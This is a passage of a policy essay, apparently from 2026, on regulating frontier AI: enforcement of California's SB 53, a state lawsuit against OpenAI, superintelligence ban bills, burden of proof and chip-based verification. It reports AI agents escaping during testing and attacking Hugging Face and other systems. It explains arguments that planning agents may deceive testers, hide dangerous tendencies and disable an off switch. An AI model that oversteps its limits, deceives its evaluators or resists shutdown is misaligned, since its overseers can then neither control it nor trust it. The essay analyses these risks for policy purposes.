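The penalties in the California lawsuit will depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation per incident for each of the two named defendants, 80 incidents would bring a total penalty of $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers instead, the total could reach $5 billion. The nuisance claim could also be expensive, because a court can order a defendant to pay for removing the danger it created. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a public nuisance case over lead paint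 in California homes.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might worry the company more than any of these sums. If an order delayed a release by a month, it could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's largest fine for one violation. Customers may also not want to buy agents from a developer that has lost control of its own. But these pressures apply only after an incident becomes known, so they give a developer another reason to keep quiet about incidents that nobody else has noticed.

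### Can regulators keep up?

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a binding request for information or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. Bonta says that OpenAI has not answered his subpoenas properly, but he cannot fine the company for that himself. If it keeps refusing, he has to ask a judge to compel it. The EU's first requests will be an early test of whether the threat of a large fine produces better answers.

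The AI Office is small for its job. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, who worked on funding research and promoting AI as well as on enforcement. The UK's AI Security Institute then had a budget of about £66 million a year, which the developer in the example above earns in roughly half a day. The institute has no rules to enforce, so it can spend its whole budget on research and testing, but it cannot make a developer explain an incident.

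Investigations could quickly overwhelm either body. One person would need about 73 working days to read the messages left by the Hugging Face attack. If each of OpenAI's 80 incidents had left as many, reading them all would take about 5,800 working days, or a full year for 26 people. Most of the incidents were surely much smaller, and investigators can use AI to sort the records. But the list covers only one company, and only the incidents it noticed.

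In California, an emergency agency receives the reports, and the attorney general can go to court. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) writes that the idea behind SB 53 is for developers to design their own safety practices and for public bodies to verify the developers' claims. Ziosi says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

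The summer's events support the second point. SB 53 did not entitle the state to an incident report on the Hugging Face attack, so the state could not use one to verify anything about it. At the August hearing, more than seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

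Governments also compete with developers for the few people who understand both the technology and the law. One member of the study's writing group has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers now works for OpenAI. Companies can benefit from hiring people who know how regulators think, but each hire leaves fewer for governments to recruit.

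### Can Washington override the states?

California's powers could also shrink before the state has fully used them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That November, some lawmakers considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left it out of the bill it passed in December. That month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

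An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for instance because it burdens trade between states. A conflict with federal law is harder to show because there is no comprehensive federal AI law. Congress could pass one, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have blocked new state requirements on incident reporting, which could include the stricter rules that Newsom's experts want.

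The new Congress looks less likely to do this. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November and has promised to introduce an AI safety bill there, according to CalMatters. He will also have a vote on any attempt to override SB 53. In 2025, state attorneys general wanted Congress to leave state laws alone, but in the summer of 2026, after the hacking incidents, a bipartisan group of them urged Congress itself to regulate large AI models and their developers.

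Even so, while the uncertainty lasts, a developer that expects a federal law to replace SB 53 has less reason to build a reporting system around it, and California has less reason to hire specialists to enforce it. Bonta's lawsuit is less vulnerable because it relies on laws against misleading the public and creating a nuisance, which apply to every business in the state. He could probably continue the case even if Congress overrode California's AI rules.

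## Should systems that cannot be shown to be controllable be forbidden?

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state has to prove its case. If the evidence is inconclusive, OpenAI should win. By contrast, a company can't sell a new medicine in the United States if its trials are inconclusive. The burden of proof therefore determines what happens when nobody knows whether something is safe, which is often true of the most capable AI models.

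### Medicines, reactors and software

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. In response, Congress required companies in 1938 to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, although they could sell it if the government did not object in time. Since 1962 they have had to wait for approval and show that the drug works. Nuclear operators must also convince a regulator that a reactor is safe enough before they may run it.

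Developers can release most software without permission, and a customer or the state has to show later that it was defective or broke the law. This is reasonable for a photo editor, since its faults do little harm and the developer can fix them with an update. Regulators are stricter about software that helps fly an aircraft.

American law treats frontier models much like other software. The EU requires their developers to assess and reduce risks, but not to get the AI Office's approval before release. A committee of British MPs wants to go further. Its proposed regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.

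That last decision matters as much as who bears the burden. Suppose the best available tests leave an 8% chance that a model has a hidden harmful tendency. If the state has to show the model is probably dangerous, it will fail, and the developer can release the model. If the developer instead has to show the chance is below 1%, it will fail too, and the model cannot be released.

A developer of a much more capable system would probably fail to meet even a looser limit today. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In support of a ban, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that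 nobody should deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without being able to control it. But that statement is about deployment, so it doesn't cover escapes during testing, such as the one by the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Could a dangerous agent pass every test?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that developers should not be allowed to build some systems at all. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose their actions by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. Their argument has four steps:

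1. A long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, since they might prevent it from reaching its goal.
2. If it is capable enough, it will behave well during tests and wait for a real opportunity.
3. Tests are therefore unlikely to reveal the danger.
4. Developers should not build a system that could permanently escape human control if nobody can test it for that danger.

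An agent can have an incentive to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day it works, and each evening there is a 1% chance that its supervisor will switch it off for good. If the agent counts only today's point, it has no reason to disable the switch. If it counts the next 365 days, it can expect about 97 points by working as normal, but it could get 364 by using the first day to disable the switch.

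Real models are less single-minded than the agent in this example. Developers train them on many kinds of task and can penalise them for interfering with a stop command. In the example, a penalty of 300 points would make the agent leave the switch alone, provided it expected to be caught. A model may also learn habits from training without planning to maximise its reward.

The incidents of 2026 are only partial evidence for the first step. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that in each case people had left an agent to work on a task for hours or days, and it had acted in ways they did not anticipate. The incidents show that an agent can overstep its limits while pursuing an ordinary task. But an agent that breaks into a server to finish its work does not necessarily have a plan to escape human control permanently. METR's time horizons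 don't settle the question either, because they don't measure how far ahead a model plans.

Models already recognise some tests, which makes the second step plausible, but hiding a dangerous tendency from every test would take much more skill. If each realistic test has a 1% chance of fooling the agent into misbehaving, and the tests are independent, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of exposing the tendency. The 2025 paper *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, as its title suggests, treats strategic behaviour as a problem that test designers should plan for. It cites economists' work on tests that the person being tested can falsify.

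However, an agent could wait for an opportunity that no tester would offer, such as control of a country's power grid. It might recognize a simulated grid as fake, and giving it control of a real one would risk the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Better test design can't fully solve this problem.

Regulators could also use evidence other than tests of behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the teams that could examine a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. Regulators could also rely on limits outside the model, such as a way to cut off its computing power. These methods weaken the claim that no one could ever show such an agent to be controllable. But they are least reliable for an agent that understands computer security better than the people who set the limits, which is the kind Cohen and colleagues worry about.

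If no evidence is good enough to prove that a system can be controlled, a rule requiring that proof becomes a ban. Whether the ban is justified depends on the harm it would prevent and the benefits society would lose. A government can withdraw a harmful drug after the first deaths, but it might be unable to regain control of a system that had copied itself around the world. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, even if the chance of losing control is fairly small.

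Such a ban would leave much of AI legal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would not act as an agent, and notes the value of narrower systems, such as those that predict protein structures. Enforcement would be difficult because someone can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out its answers. *Position* (2025), which supports Cohen and colleagues' argument, proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. That rule could cover such a program, regardless of what the model inside it was built for.

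### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington proposed bans. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the American one. The table uses ControlAI's published draft of the British bill, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the sponsors' 23 September description of the American bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

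| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Rules for other advanced AI | Developers must take precautions against improving certain dangerous skills | Development stops until a new federal department has set safety rules |
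| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus daily fines | Dissolution |
| International aim | A worldwide ban | A worldwide ban |

The British bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the country, which avoids an argument about what intelligence is. But this definition might cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. In November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers. A prosecutor could argue that an AI system able to do this makes part of the government ineffective, and the defence would answer that the damage to national security was not serious enough. A developer would not know in advance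 which argument a court would accept.

It is also hard to know in advance whether a planned system will meet the definition. ControlAI's draft deals with this by restricting "precursors", which include skills such as hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money without meaningful human direction. A developer that tries to improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If it improves one unintentionally, a court would presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer acted recklessly, but failure to take a required precaution could be enough to prove this unless the developer had evidence to the contrary. The draft therefore shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer. Following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

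This could criminalise useful work. A company might train a model to find flaws in hospital software so the hospital can fix them, but the same training could make the model better at breaking in. Under the draft, good intentions would be no defence to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence.

The American bill's definition was broader at first. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developers of existing models might have had trouble showing that theirs were outside it. The later wording is narrower, but the pause would also apply to advanced AI below the threshold. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*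 (2026). This resembles the rule for medicines, except that the new department would first have to invent the tests.

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but MPs apparently did not debate it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. The government is open to narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

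The American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The new Democratic majorities could improve its chances, since its sponsors want it to be one of the party's top priorities, but President Trump could veto it.

### A cap on AI that builds AI

California's November report proposed a narrower limit, a cap on recursive self-improvement. A state could set such a cap without defining superintelligence, because the cap would apply to how a developer builds its next model. It would also address the danger that a company's executives make decisions based on research they no longer understand.

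The difficulty is deciding how much human involvement is enough. ControlAI's draft would forbid work aimed at enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". A system would have this autonomy if it determined or strongly influenced the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. METR found that people at Anthropic still controlled the research process, and much of that research might therefore remain legal.

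But approval alone is weak evidence of control. If one researcher had to approve 500 experiments a day, she would have less than a minute for each, like the bank's loan reviewer, and the developer could still claim that a person had approved each stage. A useful cap would need to limit how much work each person approves, or come with tests of whether reviewers notice experiments that inspectors have deliberately made unsafe.

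### Why not prepare for harm instead?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose such bans. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect it to change society over decades, because businesses and public agencies adopt new tools slowly. They think governments should focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that restrictions on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

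Resilience has a strong advantage when nobody knows where the next attack will come from. A hospital with tested backups is better protected whether the attacker is a foreign government, a runaway agent or a criminal using a downloaded model. The backups would still be useful if fears of superintelligence turned out to be exaggerated, whereas a ban would have been a serious mistake.

However, the incidents of 2026 weaken the argument from slow adoption. Agents broke into other organisations' systems while developers were still testing them, so the harm did not depend on businesses adopting the technology. Resilience also offers less protection against a disaster from which society could not recover. A cautious government could take most measures to improve resilience while also restricting a small number of systems.

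The US administration objects to restrictions mainly because of China. Trump has made winning the AI race a national priority and dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed to use the word as a grander name for AI in general, so he may not have been endorsing the systems the bills would ban.

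The competition argument assumes that the winner would control what it had built. If Cohen and colleagues are right, the first country to build such an agent would lose control of it. But governments can't be sure of this. An American president might reasonably fear that China would find a way to control a system the United States had refused to build, and a Chinese leader might have the same fear about the United States. Each could keep developing such systems even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

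The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has raised another concern, that established companies may want regulation to protect them from competitors. A company with billions in revenue could afford an expensive approval process more easily than a start-up could. A complete ban on the most powerful systems is harder to explain this way, because the leading companies are closest to building them and would lose the most.

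### Slowing down without stopping

According to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), Dario Amodei argued in a September essay that developers should deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up. This position falls between banning development and racing ahead. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

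In a second essay in November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Some employees want to go further than their chief executives. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself, publicly supported the Sanders and Casar bill.

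The value of pacing depends on what researchers learn in the extra time. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about 48-fold in two years. At half that pace, it would grow about sevenfold in two years and take four years to reach the 48-fold level. The two extra years could be very valuable if researchers used them to find a reliable test for loss of control, but otherwise developers would reach the same dangerous level later with the same weak evidence.

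A better version would make each increase in capability depend on evidence. For example, a developer could train a model that works unsupervised for a week only after outside evaluators had confirmed that the developer could stop and correct its model that works unsupervised for a day. The developer would bear the burden of proof at every stage, but would not have to prove anything about systems far beyond its present ones. A good record at one stage would not guarantee safety at the next, because new abilities can appear.

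Companies may not be able to arrange this by themselves. Each would worry that a rival was secretly going faster, and competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A government could solve the legal problem by setting the limits itself, but it would still have no power over developers in other countries.

### Could one country keep to a ban?

A British ban, like a British shutdown order, would have limited reach. ControlAI's draft would apply if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, even if that part was only organising the project. A London laboratory could therefore avoid the ban by moving the whole project to Texas, but not by just renting computers there.

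A ban in the United States would affect more of the leading developers, but others are not far behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap held, a ban on training closed models beyond a given level would keep that capability out of general reach for about as long. The delay would probably be longer, because developers of open models learn from the leaders' published research and sometimes train on their models' outputs, and they would lose that help if the leaders stopped. Some would probably still reach that level eventually.

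Supporters of both bills accept that a national ban would not be enough. ControlAI's draft would require the government to seek a treaty and hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year. The American sponsors want to use export controls as well as diplomacy.

Burnham has started with a more modest aim: he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. Its core principle, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He also wants developers to be open about risks and independent experts to check their work. These principles would not ban anything by themselves, and members could agree to them but still disagree about whether a developer must prove that it can control a system before building it.

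### How could countries check each other?

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to catch cheating, and computing hardware offers the most promising one. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips or about 29 days with 100,000. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs a large electricity supply and is hard to hide.

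Governments could track the sale of chips, count them in data centres and require operators to keep records of large training runs. ControlAI's draft contains a domestic version of this system. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the suppliers knew, why. Inspectors could also test a model without letting the company watch, which would make it harder for the company to train later models to pass the test.

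Counting chips does not show what they are used for, though. A developer can use the same data centre to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A government could spread a training run over many sites, and better methods may let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Hardware checks would therefore be better at detecting a large, conventional training run than at detecting AI agents that improve the software for the next model.

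In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries, rather than individual companies, for how well they regulate civilian AI. Member countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries advanced chips. Companies would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors, and governments that wanted access to foreign markets would have a reason to regulate their own developers. But the trade restrictions would work only if the largest economies enforced them. Europe could afford to exclude a small country that ignored the rules, but excluding the United States or China would be extremely expensive. The proposal also leaves out military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to cheat.

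Those two countries have begun with a much easier step. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither measure requires a developer to slow down. The channel could still be useful if an American company's AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, because Beijing would otherwise have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. If both governments reported such incidents promptly, each would also have some evidence about whether the other would report honestly under a stricter agreement.
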